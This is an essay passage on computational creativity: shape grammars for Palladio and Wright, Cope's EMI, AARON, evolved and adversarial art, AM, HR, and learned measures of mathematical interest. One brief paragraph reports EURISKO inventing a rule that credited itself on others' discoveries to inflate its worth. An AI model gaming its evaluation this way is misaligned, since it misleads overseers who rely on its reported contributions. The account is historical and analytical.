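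*The Palladian grammar* (Stiny and Mitchell, 1978) gives such a grammar for the villas of Andrea Palladio, the sixteenth-century Italian architect. Palladio had published his plans and design advice in a treatise, the *Quattro Libri*. Stiny and Mitchell translated some of their 72 rules directly from the advice and inferred others from the plans. The rules apply in eight stages, which a small invented villa can illustrate. Measurements are in Palladio's unit, the foot of Vicenza, and walls are two feet thick.

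1. **Grid.** Start from a point on a north–south axis. Place a rectangle across the axis, add a matching pair on either side, and repeat for a second row. The outer columns are 16 feet wide and the central one 21. The front row is 16 feet deep and the back row 24.
2. **Outer wall.** Draw a rectangle around the grid. There are now six rooms.
3. **Room layout.** Merge the two central rooms into a hall. It takes in the wall that separated them, so it measures 21 feet by 42.
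4. **Wall shifts.** Palladio occasionally moved an inner wall off the grid. The step is optional, and this villa omits it.
5. **Entrances.** Put a portico at the front end of the hall and leave the back end plain.
6. **Columns.** Choose one of the permitted arrangements for the portico.
7. **Windows and doors.** Put a window in the middle of each stretch of outer wall that is not on the axis, which gives eight windows. Side doors may go only where a line between two facing windows crosses an inner wall, and there are six such places. The outside doors go on the axis.
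8. **Termination.** Erase the labels.

The dimensions also follow Palladio's advice. He listed seven room shapes as the most beautiful: the circle, the square, and rectangles whose length is √2, 1⅓, 1½, 1⅔ or 2 times their width. In this villa the front side rooms are square, the back ones are 1½ times as long as they are wide, and the hall is twice as long as it is wide.

The last stage also rejects some plans. If the designer had merged the two rooms on each side as well as the two in the middle, no part of the wall between the front and back rows would remain, and the drawing would have only one row of rooms. The rules would then not allow the labels to be erased, so the derivation would never finish. If every room stays within its own column, this grid has three valid layouts, in which the designer merges the central pair, the side pairs, or nothing.

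One can count the layouts on larger grids in the same way. In *Counting Palladian Plans*, Stiny and Mitchell (1978) catalogued every possible room layout on 3 × 3 and 5 × 3 grids and identified the ones Palladio had used. Most of his villas are based on the 5 × 3 grid. Each layout can produce many plans, because its rooms can have different dimensions. According to *A Possible Palladian Villa* (1991), Freedman and Hersey showed that an architect choosing those dimensions has to follow further rules. *The Design Space of Schematic Palladian Plans for Two Villa Topologies* (2001) took the layouts of two actual villas, cycled through possible dimensions by computer, and discarded plans that broke known constraints, such as one against rooms more than twice as long as they are wide. The number of "possible Palladian villas" therefore depends on how much of Palladio's practice researchers have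 written down, since each later rule removed plans that the earlier grammar had accepted.

### The fireplace and the balcony

Frank Lloyd Wright's Prairie houses, built in the American Midwest around 1900, have long horizontal lines and overlapping volumes. They are a harder case because Wright did not publish a treatise with rules for the size of a room. Koning and Eizenberg (1981) derived a grammar from eleven of the houses in *The Language of the Prairie*. They complained that existing accounts of the style, which praised its balance or organic qualities, gave little help to anyone who wanted to design another house in it.

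Their grammar begins with a fireplace and adds blocks around it, with separate blocks for different household functions. The blocks run into one another to form a basic composition, which later rules elaborate into a complete exterior. They resemble the wooden blocks designed by the educator Friedrich Froebel, which Wright played with as a child.

The order of these decisions explains why Boden calls the fireplace fundamental and the balcony superficial. Many later decisions depend on the fireplace, so changing it changes the structure of the whole house. The decision to include a balcony affects only the balcony's own appearance and ornament, so a designer can add one at the end without moving any rooms. Boden concludes that exploring the style by varying fireplaces can lead to deeper surprises than putting balconies in unexpected places.

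This result is useful because a list of typical features would give fireplaces and balconies one entry each. But it depends on how the grammar is written. *A new palladian shape grammar* describes a different set of rules for Palladio's villas, which subdivides a shape instead of assembling one from a grid, to test whether different grammars can generate the same designs. If they can, a choice that comes early in one grammar may come late in another, and the houses alone don't determine which choices are deep. The conclusion probably holds for the fireplace, because moving a massive chimney at the centre of a house disturbs the rooms around it under any set of rules. Depth also has no bearing on quality, since moving the fireplace might produce a more surprising house that is worse to live in.

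### Who judged the new houses

Koning and Eizenberg illustrated their grammar with three new houses. Boden reports that to "the initiated eye", that of people who know Wright's work, every new house of this kind falls within the genre. She does not say whether the houses are good, and three examples that Koning and Eizenberg chose to publish cannot show what proportion of the grammar's output would be good.

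Stiny and Mitchell set three tests for a description of a style: it should show what the known buildings have in common, allow someone to decide whether another building belongs, and provide the means to design new ones. A grammar could pass all three and still generate mostly dull villas. They left evaluation to a further "aesthetic system", which would start from the grammar and add criteria corresponding to Palladio's own. In Wiggins's terms, they had written R but not yet E. The publisher of Hersey and Freedman's later book on the villas claims that their computer produces plans and façades stylistically indistinguishable from Palladio's, but this claim also concerns only style.

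There is still some reason to expect a fairly high yield, because Palladio's rules preserve part of the effect he intended. He wanted windows and doors to face one another so that a person could see through the house from end to end, which he said gave "both beauty and cool air in summer". The grammar turns this into a rule about where a line may cross a wall, so every plan it generates has the view and the draught. But the grammar leaves out the reasons given in Palladio's book. Someone building in a cold and windy place could read them and decide not to align the doors, while a program with only the line-crossing rule would go on aligning them.

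Other values were left out of the rules. Stiny and Mitchell's grammar covers ground plans but not façades. *The Language of Frank Lloyd Wright's Prairie Houses* describes earlier computational work on Wright as based solely on formal composition, and adds the houses' social and functional properties, which affect whether a family can live in them comfortably. Koile's *Formalizing Abstract Characteristics of Style* comes closer to an evaluation function. Her prototype, The Architect's Collaborator, lets a designer state a quality such as privacy or shelter, relates it to details of physical form, and assesses a design for it. She reports successful experiments on the Prairie houses. Privacy is a reason to like a house of any style, so a criterion like this could still apply if the grammar changed.

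The share of good houses that a set of rules covers depends on which houses are counted. Stiny and Mitchell's rules generate the main features of most of the villas in Palladio's treatise, so they probably cover a large share of good Palladian plans, but they cover almost none of the world's good houses. An architect who wants another Palladian villa can accept that limit, and Boden's substitution looks reasonable for that purpose, though the support for it is expert opinion about style rather than any measured yield.

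### Cope's EMI

Music offers a better test, because people can hear a new piece without building anything. Boden mentions a dice game by Mozart in which players throw a die to decide the order of short passages he had composed. The result is always coherent because Mozart wrote the passages to fit together. The American composer David Cope found a way to recombine passages that nobody had written for that purpose. His program, Experiments in Musical Intelligence (EMI, or Emmy), produced works in the styles of Bach, Mozart, Chopin, Mahler, Scott Joplin and others.

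Bach's chorales show the basic method. The program cuts each chorale into short units, such as single beats, and stores each unit with the notes its voices move to next. To compose, it picks an opening unit, looks up the notes that came next, and chooses another unit that starts on those notes. If the next notes form a chord with C in the bass and E, G and C above it, and six units in the collection begin with that exact chord, any of the six can follow. Each will join as smoothly as the original did, because every voice moves to the note Bach moved it to. With six options at each of 30 joins, there would be about 2 × 10²³ possible chorales.

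Music whose passages join smoothly can still lack overall direction. Cope therefore had the program analyse each passage's role, such as making a statement, preparing for one or bringing one to a close, and use the passage in a role similar to the one it had in the original. Boden describes the result as a set of powerful musical grammars, in a notation that came from programs for parsing sentences.

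The program also relies on what Cope called signatures, which are short patterns of melody, harmony, rhythm or ornament, usually a few beats long, that recur in several works by one composer. It finds them by searching the works for passages that nearly match. It keeps signatures largely intact when it recombines the rest of the music, because cutting them up would destroy what listeners recognise. If the matching is too strict, the program finds almost nothing, and if it is too loose, the program counts commonplace scales and chords as signatures. Cope had to adjust such settings until the results sounded right, so the analysis depended partly on his ear even before the program composed anything.

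Signatures seem to capture a composer's real habits. According to Boden, EMI often composes a phrase nearly identical to a signature it was never given, which suggests that those habits are systematic enough to be inferred from the other material. Boden also describes a program that improvises jazz in the manner of Charlie Parker, using a large stock of his motifs. She thinks its programmer could identify the motifs and judge how to use them only because he was an accomplished saxophonist. Cope's pattern matching automates some of that work, but neither program contains an explicit statement of what makes a phrase by Parker or Bach worth hearing, which is encoded implicitly and mostly in the source works.

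The best-known listening test took place at the University of Oregon in 1997, and George Johnson described it in the *New York Times*. The pianist Winifred Kerner played three keyboard pieces in Bach's style, one by Bach, one by EMI and one by Steve Larson, who taught music theory at the university. The audience had to say which was which, and they mistook EMI's piece for Bach's and Larson's for the computer's.

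The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter ran similar tests in his lectures, where the audience heard a mazurka by Chopin and one by EMI. At the Eastman School of Music, many listeners, including faculty members, chose EMI's as the genuine one. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter had predicted that a program able to compose like Chopin or Bach would first have to live in the world and struggle with it as a person does. Boden recounts that he changed his mind after playing some of EMI's mazurkas himself. He was a fine amateur pianist who knew the genre well, so his opinion carries some weight, and unlike the audience votes it was partly about quality. He found the music expressive, which disturbed him, and in a 2001 essay he considered whether Chopin, music or the human mind might be shallower than he had believed.

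Hofstadter also recognised a less gloomy explanation, which is that EMI's mazurkas depend on Chopin's. If the expression in a mazurka lies partly in its turns of phrase, a program that preserves them will preserve some of the expression, just as Palladio's rules preserve the draught. EMI would then be evidence about how much of a composer's value survives recombination, and would not imply that the composer is shallower than we thought.

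The tests are weak measurements of yield. When several hundred people hear the same piece, they give several hundred opinions about a sample of one from the program's output. Listeners also voted on who had composed the music, not on how good it was. Cope chose the works in the database, adjusted the program and decided which results to release, so the pieces were not a random sample, and critics objected that his selection accounted for much of the apparent success. Selection can have a large effect. Suppose that only one EMI piece in ten would convince an audience, and that Cope could always recognise such a piece. If he generated 20 and played the best, he would have a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, chance of playing a convincing one. To audiences, the program would seem to succeed about 88% of the time, although its yield is 10%.

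The convincing pieces remain convincing despite this objection, since composers throw away drafts too, and Chopin's published pieces are ones that he or his executors thought worth keeping. But the objection does mean that the working system was the program together with Cope, who supplied E. Testing the program without him would require playing listeners a random sample from a complete run. Coverage is easier to judge. EMI can compose only in the manner of the works it has analysed, so each database leaves out nearly all good music.

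Many listeners objected to EMI's music because it came from a computer, so changing the notes could not have satisfied them. Boden reports that some people refused to hear it for this reason, while others liked it but saw no need to treasure it because a computer could produce an unlimited amount. In 2005 Cope destroyed the database he had spent 25 years building, partly so that EMI would have a finite body of work, as dead composers do. If the value of a piece depends on who wrote it and how many others there are, an evaluation function that takes only the notes as input cannot measure all of that value, and a blind listening test excludes this part by design.

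### AARON

Harold Cohen was already a successful abstract painter in the 1960s when he turned to programming, hoping to understand his own creativity better. He wrote the rules for his program, AARON, himself and kept revising them for decades. AARON has no database of other people's pictures. The version that drew portraits built an internal three-dimensional figure from 900 control points, 300 of them for the face and head, then drew a line around it. A version he exhibited in 1995 also painted, choosing its colours mainly by how light or dark they were.

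AARON's random choices made each picture unpredictable, but all the pictures from one version of the program shared a style. Galleries around the world exhibited them. Cohen called himself a first-class colourist and AARON a world-class one, because it arrived at colour schemes that he would not have had the courage to try. But AARON could not examine a finished picture, prefer one to another or correct a failure. To improve the pictures, Cohen looked at them and rewrote the program.

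The yield of Cohen's program, by his taste and the curators', was evidently high enough for galleries to hang its pictures, although this counts only the pictures someone chose to show. Cohen wrote the rules to suit his own values, so he could change a rule as soon as he disliked its results, whereas anyone writing a grammar of Prairie houses has to infer Wright's decisions from his buildings. Cohen did not aim for coverage, since each version of the program was meant to make one kind of picture.

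### Loosening the rules: Sims and Latham

AARON's style changed only when Cohen changed it. Programs that evolve images alter their own rules, and two from around 1990 did so to very different degrees.

In Karl Sims's program, an image is a formula that gives a colour for each point. For example, setting the brightness at position (x, y) to sin(10x) produces vertical stripes. A small mutation might change the formula to sin(12x), which makes the stripes narrower. The program can also put one whole formula inside another. Suppose a second image has the formula x² + y² and so gets brighter away from the centre. Nesting that formula in the first gives sin(10(x² + y²)), which produces concentric rings that resemble neither parent. After many generations, the formulas can be nested several levels deep.

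People chose the parents of each generation, but according to Boden they could not steer the program very well. A visitor who wanted to develop a certain colour or shape soon got unwanted features, because a radical mutation could disrupt the picture at any time. Boden argues that an automatic evaluation function would not have prevented this.

A numerical example illustrates her point. Suppose a visitor picks a picture that scores 10 points above average for her taste. If its offspring keep 90% of that advantage on average, the next batch starts 9 points ahead, and she can build on it. If they keep only 10%, the batch starts 1 point ahead, and she is almost back where she began, even though her judgement is equally good. When a change of rules breaks the resemblance between parent and offspring, past choices are little help in finding good pictures, and even a perfect E can do little more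 than pick the best of each batch.

The sculptor William Latham, who worked with the programmer Stephen Todd, was more cautious. His program generated three-dimensional forms, and mutations could do little more than alter numerical settings. He ruled out nesting one image program in another. The forms still surprised him, and he said he could not have imagined them unaided, but they remained recognisably his. Boden describes the changes as affecting relatively superficial dimensions of his style, which makes them more like changes to a house's balcony than to its fireplace. She adds that a professional artist may want to learn the possibilities and limits of one family of forms before moving on to another.

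Sims's rules admit an enormous range of images. In the terms of the substitution test, their coverage must be large compared with Latham's and their yield correspondingly low, so people have to judge every generation. Latham's rules admit only variations on forms he had already developed, so he could expect most of the results to interest him, but they exclude nearly everything else. Boden suggests a compromise between loose and strict rules, in which the program nests formulas very rarely. Small mutations would then explore a style for a while, and an occasional large one would start a new style, which might last long enough for someone to find out whether it was any good.

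Even then, people might reject the new style at first and accept it later, as happened with van Gogh. Johnson (2021), in *Aesthetics, Artificial Intelligence, and Search-based Art*, sees a technical problem here, because search programs are normally designed on the assumption that an item's score is the same whenever they compute it. The philosopher Arthur Danto argued that judgements of art depend on the surrounding art world, so the same work can rightly be judged differently at different times. Johnson thinks fixed formulas remain useful chiefly for making new works in a known style. For other works, a programmer would need a formula E that changes as the audience does.

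### Rewarding departure from known styles

In 2017, Ahmed Elgammal and colleagues at Rutgers University tried to write part of such an E. Their program, the Creative Adversarial Network (CAN), adapted the generative adversarial network, then a leading method of image generation. In the ordinary version, one neural network generates images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. The generator is rewarded for fooling the second network, and therefore for imitation. Elgammal's team trained CAN on about 81,000 paintings from the fifteenth to the twentieth century, with labels for 25 styles such as Baroque, Impressionism and Cubism.

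They gave the second network an additional job, which was to say which of the 25 styles an image belonged to. The generator now had to produce images that passed as art but left the style classifier undecided. If p_k is the probability that the classifier assigns to style k, and there are K styles, a simplified version of the penalty for being recognisable is

penalty = −(1/K) × Σ log p_k

The penalty is smallest, about 3.2, when the classifier assigns each of the 25 styles the same probability, 4%. It rises to about 4.4 for an image to which the classifier assigns a 76% probability of being Impressionist and 1% for each of the other styles.

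The design follows a theory of the psychologist Colin Martindale, who held that artists must keep increasing novelty because audiences grow used to what they have seen, but that audiences dislike too much novelty at once. The instruction to depart from known styles is explicit in the formula. The requirement to pass as art, which is supposed to keep the departure moderate, is implicit in what the network learned from the collection of paintings.

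The team showed images to 18 people recruited online and asked whether a human artist or a computer had made each one. The comparison sets were Abstract Expressionist paintings, works from the 2016 Art Basel fair, and images from an ordinary adversarial network.

| Source of the images | Share of answers that said "human artist" |
|---|---|
| Abstract Expressionist paintings | 85% |
| CAN | 53% |
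| Works shown at Art Basel 2016 | 41% |
| Ordinary adversarial network | 35% |

CAN's lead over the art fair, which press coverage emphasized, shows that the question is a poor measure of value. Professional artists whose work a major fair had accepted ranked below a program, mainly because their work looked less like what viewers expect from a painter. In another test, viewers rated CAN's images higher on average than both sets of human works for qualities such as visual structure and how intentional or inspiring they seemed. These ratings are closer to a judgement of quality, but the viewers were few and saw everything on a screen, which takes more away from a large canvas than from a digital picture.

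Another of the team's comparisons is more informative because it isolates the effect of rewarding ambiguity. They trained a similar network that also learned the style labels but received no such reward. Shown one image from each program, viewers chose CAN's as more novel about 60% of the time and as more appealing about as often. Departing from the known styles therefore did not make the images less appealing, and may have made them slightly more so. Among these systems, this comparison comes closest to a controlled experiment on how leaving an accepted style affects value.

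It is less clear that CAN moved toward any particular new style. It uses a classifier's uncertainty about an image's style as a proxy for novelty, but an image can be hard to classify because it mixes familiar styles or has few distinctive features. Most of CAN's images were abstract. The team suggested that the program might have picked up the direction of art history, but abstraction may just be an easy way to avoid looking like a Baroque portrait or an Impressionist landscape. CAN also penalizes a good picture for belonging to any style on its list, whereas Stiny and Mitchell's rules exclude good houses outside the Palladian style.

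CAN's list of 25 style labels is fixed. If its blurred abstractions became popular, painters would copy them and critics would soon name the style, but the classifier would have no label for it. The classifier would still not place new examples clearly in any of the 25 styles, so the program would still be rewarded for novelty when it produced more of the same.

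## Programs that look for interesting mathematics

A program that works in mathematics has one advantage over a program that paints, because a proof can establish that a result is correct. But a correct result may still be of no interest. A machine can start from the axioms of arithmetic and derive one true statement after another, such as 17 + 26 = 43 or the fact that no multiple of ten is prime. This method, called the British Museum algorithm since the 1950s, yields almost nothing that anyone would call mathematics, as Gangloff points out in *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026). In Wiggins's terms, truth is a rule of membership (R) with a yield close to zero, so a program that looks for new mathematics needs an evaluation function (E) from the start.

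### AM's agenda

Douglas Lenat wrote one of the earliest programs that look for interesting mathematics for his doctoral thesis at Stanford in 1976. The program, AM, short for Automated Mathematician, began with about a hundred elementary concepts concerning sets, lists and operations on them. Numbers were not among these concepts. AM stored each concept as a form with spaces for its definition, examples, relations to other concepts and a numerical rating of its worth. It looked for patterns among examples and recorded them as conjectures, but it could not prove anything.

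AM chose its tasks from an agenda, a list in which each task had a priority and a set of reasons for doing it. A task might be to find examples of one concept or to generalise another. AM repeatedly took the task with the highest priority and worked on it for a limited time and with limited memory. As it worked, its rules of thumb added more tasks to the agenda. If a rule produced a new reason for a task already on the agenda, that task's priority rose. AM had 243 such rules, according to *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025).

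Many of the rules concerned how interesting a concept was. A concept became more interesting if all its examples shared a property that was rare elsewhere, if AM had reached it by more than one route, or if it was linked to a concept that was already interesting. It became less interesting if AM could find hardly any examples. Because the rules are written out explicitly, a mathematician can read them and object. They might object to the last rule, for instance, because perfect numbers such as 6 and 28 are very rare, yet people have studied them since antiquity.

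AM reached the prime numbers by applying its rules. It had already arrived at multiplication, and it reversed this to get an operation that takes a number and returns its divisors. One rule was to look at the inputs for which an interesting operation gives extreme results, so AM collected the numbers with very few divisors.

| Number of divisors | Numbers |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, … |
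| 3 | 4, 9, 25, 49, … |

The numbers with no divisors or one gave AM too little to work with. It found that the numbers with three divisors were all perfect squares, and that their square roots all had exactly two divisors. This unexpected link raised the worth of the numbers with two divisors, which are the primes, and AM went on to study them. It later conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes and, as Christian Goldbach had in 1742, that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes. AM also looked at the opposite extreme and found numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, which Srinivasa Ramanujan had investigated in 1915.

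The result was impressive because no rule mentioned primes. But the same general rules also produced many concepts that nobody wanted, such as the class of numbers that are the sum of two primes in exactly one way. This class includes 8 (3 + 5) but not 10 (3 + 7 or 5 + 5), and little seems to follow from belonging to it. As runs went on, the new concepts became mostly dull, because Lenat had written most of the rules for sets and lists, and they worked poorly for numbers. He could also interrupt a run and direct AM to a concept he liked, so he supplied part of E himself, as Cope did for EMI.

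### What Lisp supplied

Graeme Ritchie, who later proposed rating a program's output for typicality and quality, examined AM with Keith Hanna in "AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology" (1984). They argued that Lenat's published accounts of how the program worked were inconsistent. A one-line English rule in the thesis could stand for a good deal of unexplained code, and some of the rules AM used to reach the natural numbers seemed too specific to have any other use. If Lenat wrote a rule with a known discovery in mind, then AM's success with that rule is evidence of his knowledge of mathematics but little evidence of the rule's value as a general standard of interest.

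Lenat and John Seely Brown gave a different explanation in "Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work" (1984). AM defined its concepts as short Lisp programs and often made new concepts by altering those programs slightly. Lisp's basic operations act on lists and define things by recursion, much as elementary mathematics does. A small change to a short Lisp program is therefore unusually likely to mean something to a mathematician.

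Their example was equality. In Lisp, two lists are equal if their first items are equal and the remainders of the two lists are also equal. Deleting the condition about first items turns "equal" into "of the same length". The shortened test removes one item from each list at a time, and the lists match if they run out together. (A B C) therefore matches (X Y Z) but not (X Y), which runs out early. From there AM reached the natural numbers by treating all lists of the same length as the same thing.

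No one had programmed AM to treat length as an interesting property of a list. But John McCarthy had drawn on the mathematics of recursive functions when he designed Lisp, the language AM used. Small changes to Lisp code were therefore more likely to produce interesting mathematics, even before AM applied any rule about what is interesting. This is an example of implicit encoding by representation.

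Results from Lenat's next program, EURISKO, give some support to the diagnosis. EURISKO stored its rules of thumb in the same form as its mathematical concepts, so it could alter the rules too. When Lenat wrote the rules as long pieces of Lisp, small changes usually produced nonsense. The results improved after he divided each rule into many short parts with distinct meanings. It is still unclear how much of AM's success came from the language and how much from the rules. To separate the two, someone would have to run AM's rules on concepts written in a deliberately unmathematical language.

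EURISKO also produced an early case of over-optimisation. It recorded which rules had contributed to each valuable discovery and raised their worth. One of the rules it created searched for recent valuable discoveries and added its own name as a contributor. The rule's worth rose almost to the maximum, although it had discovered nothing.

### Hand-written measures and evolved ones

Simon Colton's program HR, named after Hardy and Ramanujan, used far fewer rules than AM. In the late 1990s, Colton, Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh gave it a small set of operations for building concepts and several short formulas for scoring them. One of HR's concepts was the refactorable number, which is divisible by the number of divisors it has. Nine is refactorable because it has three divisors and is divisible by 3. Mathematicians had already described these numbers under another name, but HR found them independently.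 Tsoukalas and colleagues rebuilt five of HR's scoring formulas.

| Measure | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | 1 divided by the number of steps that built the concept |
| Parsimony | 1 divided by the number of inputs and outputs in each example |
| Applicability | The share of known instances that are examples of the concept |
| Productivity | The share of concepts whose construction used this one |
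| Novelty | A score from the share of concepts that have the same examples |

Among the numbers from 1 to 10, only 1, 2, 8 and 9 are refactorable, so the concept's applicability on that range is 0.4. Comprehensibility depends on which concepts the program starts with. Suppose it has only the successor function, which adds 1. Repeating that function gives addition, repeating addition gives multiplication, and setting the two factors equal gives squaring. Squaring takes three steps, so its comprehensibility is 1/3.

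Each formula can easily give a high score to something worthless. Every number is divisible by 1, so "divisible by 1" has an applicability of 1, the highest possible. HR combined several measures to avoid this, but then someone has to choose their weights.

Tsoukalas and colleagues used a search to choose how to score interest. In their environment, FERMAT, a program develops a theory from a few definitions. It has nine operations for making new definitions and four for making conjectures, and it sends the conjectures to Z3, an automatic theorem prover. At each step the program samples some existing definitions, favoring those with high scores for interest, lists the operations it could apply to them, tries several, and scores the results before choosing one.

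A language model writes the programs that produce these scores, using a method called EvoAbstract. The model is given several scoring programs that have done well and writes a new one. FERMAT then runs using the new program's scores, and the better FERMAT performs, the more likely the program is to be used as an example later. Every eight rounds, a language model also extracts useful pieces of code from the successful programs and stores them as named functions for later programs to use. Without this last step, EvoAbstract is essentially FunSearch, an earlier method for evolving programs.

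Tsoukalas and colleagues scored programs on how much known mathematics they rediscovered. For number theory, they listed 180 definitions, theorems and conjectures, mostly from an introductory textbook, and a program earned one point for each item it reached within a minute. They made a similar list of 67 items for the finite field with 27 elements, a small number system with its own addition and multiplication. The results below are average points per run.

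| Guide to exploration | Start: zero, successor, equality | Start: basic arithmetic | Start: finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| HR's applicability | 4.95 | 5.71 | 2.89 |
| HR's comprehensibility | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| HR's measures, equally weighted | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| Programs GPT-4o wrote in one attempt (average) | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
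| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

EvoAbstract earned nearly three times as many points as the best hand-written measure when it started from basic arithmetic, but only 17% more when it started from zero and successor. Most of the gain comes from evolution, since FunSearch beat EvoAbstract from two of the three starting points, and where it lost, the gap was small compared with the variation between EvoAbstract's runs. The comparison also favors the evolved programs. Evolution selected them for their scores on these particular lists, and the table reports the best program from each run, whereas HR's formulas were written before the lists existed.

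One evolved program, the best that EvoAbstract found in its main run from zero and successor, scores a concept as

score = 1.3 × (0.20 × influence + 0.15 × depth + 0.15 × connectivity + 0.10 × uniqueness + 0.10 × complexity + 0.05 × example balance + 0.05 × rule diversity + …)

The omitted terms, each with a weight of 0.10, cover the concept's age, its number of inputs and whether it is a proved theorem. The multiplier for a conjecture is 1.2. Influence is the number of items that led to the concept or came from it, divided by one plus the number of concepts and conjectures in the theory. Rule diversity is higher if many different operations went into building the concept.

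Because the program is readable, anyone can check whether its parts do what their names suggest. The term called "uniqueness" depends only on how many examples a concept has, not on how many other concepts share them. It counts the examples that are not also non-examples and divides by the number of examples plus one. No example can also be a non-example, so a concept with n distinct examples always scores n/(n + 1), which is 0.9 for nine examples and 0.99 for ninety-nine. A person could delete the term or replace it with a real test of uniqueness.

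The explorations recovered addition, multiplication, divisibility and the function that counts divisors from the most basic starting point, and powers and primes from basic arithmetic. They found few of the listed conjectures. Some of the best-scoring programs also scored equality too highly, which filled the theory with redundant statements. The reward comes from a textbook whose writers had already decided which parts of number theory deserve a student's time. A concept that isn't on the list gets no reward, however good it is, unless it helps the program reach one that is. Gangloff overlooks this in describing the method as learning interest independently of what humans select.

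### What mathematicians single out

Textbook lists are short, and their contents are mostly old. Gangloff looked for larger records of mathematicians' choices in Mathlib, the main library for Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Mathlib has about 237,000 theorems written by hand, most of them minor steps towards something else. The people who maintain it leave three kinds of evidence about which ones stand out:

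- **Marked:** the introduction to a file lists the theorem among its main results. This applies to 3,205 theorems.
- **Listed:** the theorem appears on one of four lists, such as a well-known list of 100 theorems or the topics of an undergraduate curriculum.
- **Named:** a comment calls the theorem by a name, such as Fermat's little theorem. This applies to 1,684 theorems.

The three groups overlap very little. Gangloff then described each theorem by 15 features that a program can compute as soon as someone has proved it. They include the length of the statement, the length of the proof relative to the statement, the height of the chain of earlier results that the proof rests on, and the spread of those results across different subfields. Each feature enters as a percentile within the theorem's own subfield, so a proof longer than 90% of the proofs in algebra counts as 0.9 there. The score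 is a weighted sum,

I(x) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

where the p's are the percentiles for theorem x and the w's are weights. The chance that mathematicians single the theorem out is 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + I(x)))), where b reflects how rarely they single anything out. This is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. Fitting it to one of the three records gives the weights for that record, and Gangloff tested them on files left out of the fitting.

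The test uses AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen theorem from the singled-out group scores higher than a randomly chosen one from the rest. Suppose two singled-out theorems score 0.9 and 0.4, and three others score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The singled-out theorem scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Gangloff compared theorems only within a subfield and averaged the results.

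| Basis of the ranking | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Height of the chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| How much later proofs use the theorem | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language model shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| All 15 features plus the language model | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

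The combined features clearly outperform either single feature in the table, which counts against systems that judge theorems by one quantity. Adding information about later use to the 15 features changes the results very little, so an exploring program could score a theorem at once, without waiting to see what other people build on it.

An AUROC of 0.783 is not yet enough for a reliable filter. Only about 1.4% of the theorems are marked. If the scores of marked and unmarked theorems both followed normal distributions with the same spread, a cut-off that let through 1% of the unmarked theorems would let through about 11% of the marked ones. Roughly 13% of the theorems above the cut-off would then be marked. That is about ten times the rate from random choice, but most of the selected theorems would still be unmarked, and the program would miss most of the marked ones.

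The weights turn out to be much the same for all three records. Gangloff fitted one shared set, together with small adjustments for each record, and measured what happens without the adjustments. For marked theorems, the AUROC falls from 0.783 to 0.758. Since 0.5 is chance, the shared weights keep

(0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5) = 91%

of the signal. They keep 99% for listed theorems and 98% for named ones. The score rises if the proof is long for its statement, rests on a deep chain of results from several subfields, and leads to something unlike earlier theorems. It falls if the statement is surprising to a general language model. Mathematicians in different subfields might seem likely to value different things, but giving each subfield its own weights made the predictions slightly worse. Individual authors do differ. Gangloff estimated the personal preferences of about 500 of them from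 two separate halves of their papers, and the halves agreed more than chance would explain, though these preferences were small compared with the shared weights.

The language model, Qwen2.5-32B, dates from 2024, and a newer one might do better. It was also given only each theorem's statement, while the features used the proof too. When Gangloff gave it the proof as well, on a sample of about 24,000 theorems, it tied with the features on marked and named theorems and beat them on listed ones, by 0.820 to 0.775. Gangloff attributes this lead to knowledge of the canon, meaning the results that people teach, survey and count as landmarks. Measurements of a theorem's own statement and proof can't include that knowledge.

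The model's lead was about as large for the undergraduate curriculum as for lists of landmarks, which is some evidence that it was not simply remembering famous statements. The evidence is weak, because undergraduate theorems appear in many textbooks and are also easy to remember. A stronger test used 1,418 papers posted after the model's release and asked the model to pick out the results that their authors had stated in the introductions. It did slightly better on these than on older papers, so at least in that task it was not relying on having read them. Whatever the mechanism, the features capture part of what mathematicians value, and the model adds more that it learned from their writing.

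### Whether the chosen theorems are the interesting ones

The study measures interest only if mathematicians tend to single out what they find interesting. Gangloff states this as an assumption and lists ways it can fail. A result by a famous author attracts more attention than an equally good one by someone obscure. A result is named after whoever proved it first, even if a later version is better. A curriculum may include a theorem because it is easy to prove in class. Conversely, an interesting lemma can go unnoticed inside a long proof.

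Gangloff responds that these distortions affect different records. Fame may influence names, and teaching may influence curricula, but neither determines which results a file marks as its main ones. A pattern that appears in all three records is therefore unlikely to come from one distortion. The features also contain no authors or dates, and the language model is not given theorem names. This is a good argument against distortions that affect only one record.

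It works less well against anything the records share. A main result is usually what the rest of the file leads up to, so it tends to rest on a long chain of lemmas whether or not anyone finds it interesting. Named theorems and landmarks are often the endpoints of a longer development too. Some of the weight on depth may therefore reflect a theorem's role in an exposition rather than how interesting it is. Gangloff found that a theorem's position in its file adds almost nothing to the features, but this does not rule out that explanation, because depth itself could be a sign of that role.

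Results from Metamath, a separate library of formal proofs, suggest that much depends on the choice of record. The shared weights from Mathlib predicted which Metamath theorems were on the list of 100 nearly as well as weights fitted to Metamath itself (AUROC 0.769 against 0.778). But for results whose names do not refer to a person, such as the commutative law, the AUROC was 0.416, which is worse than guessing. Most of these are elementary laws with short proofs. If the commutative law is important but not interesting, then a name is not good evidence of interest, and names are one of the three records.

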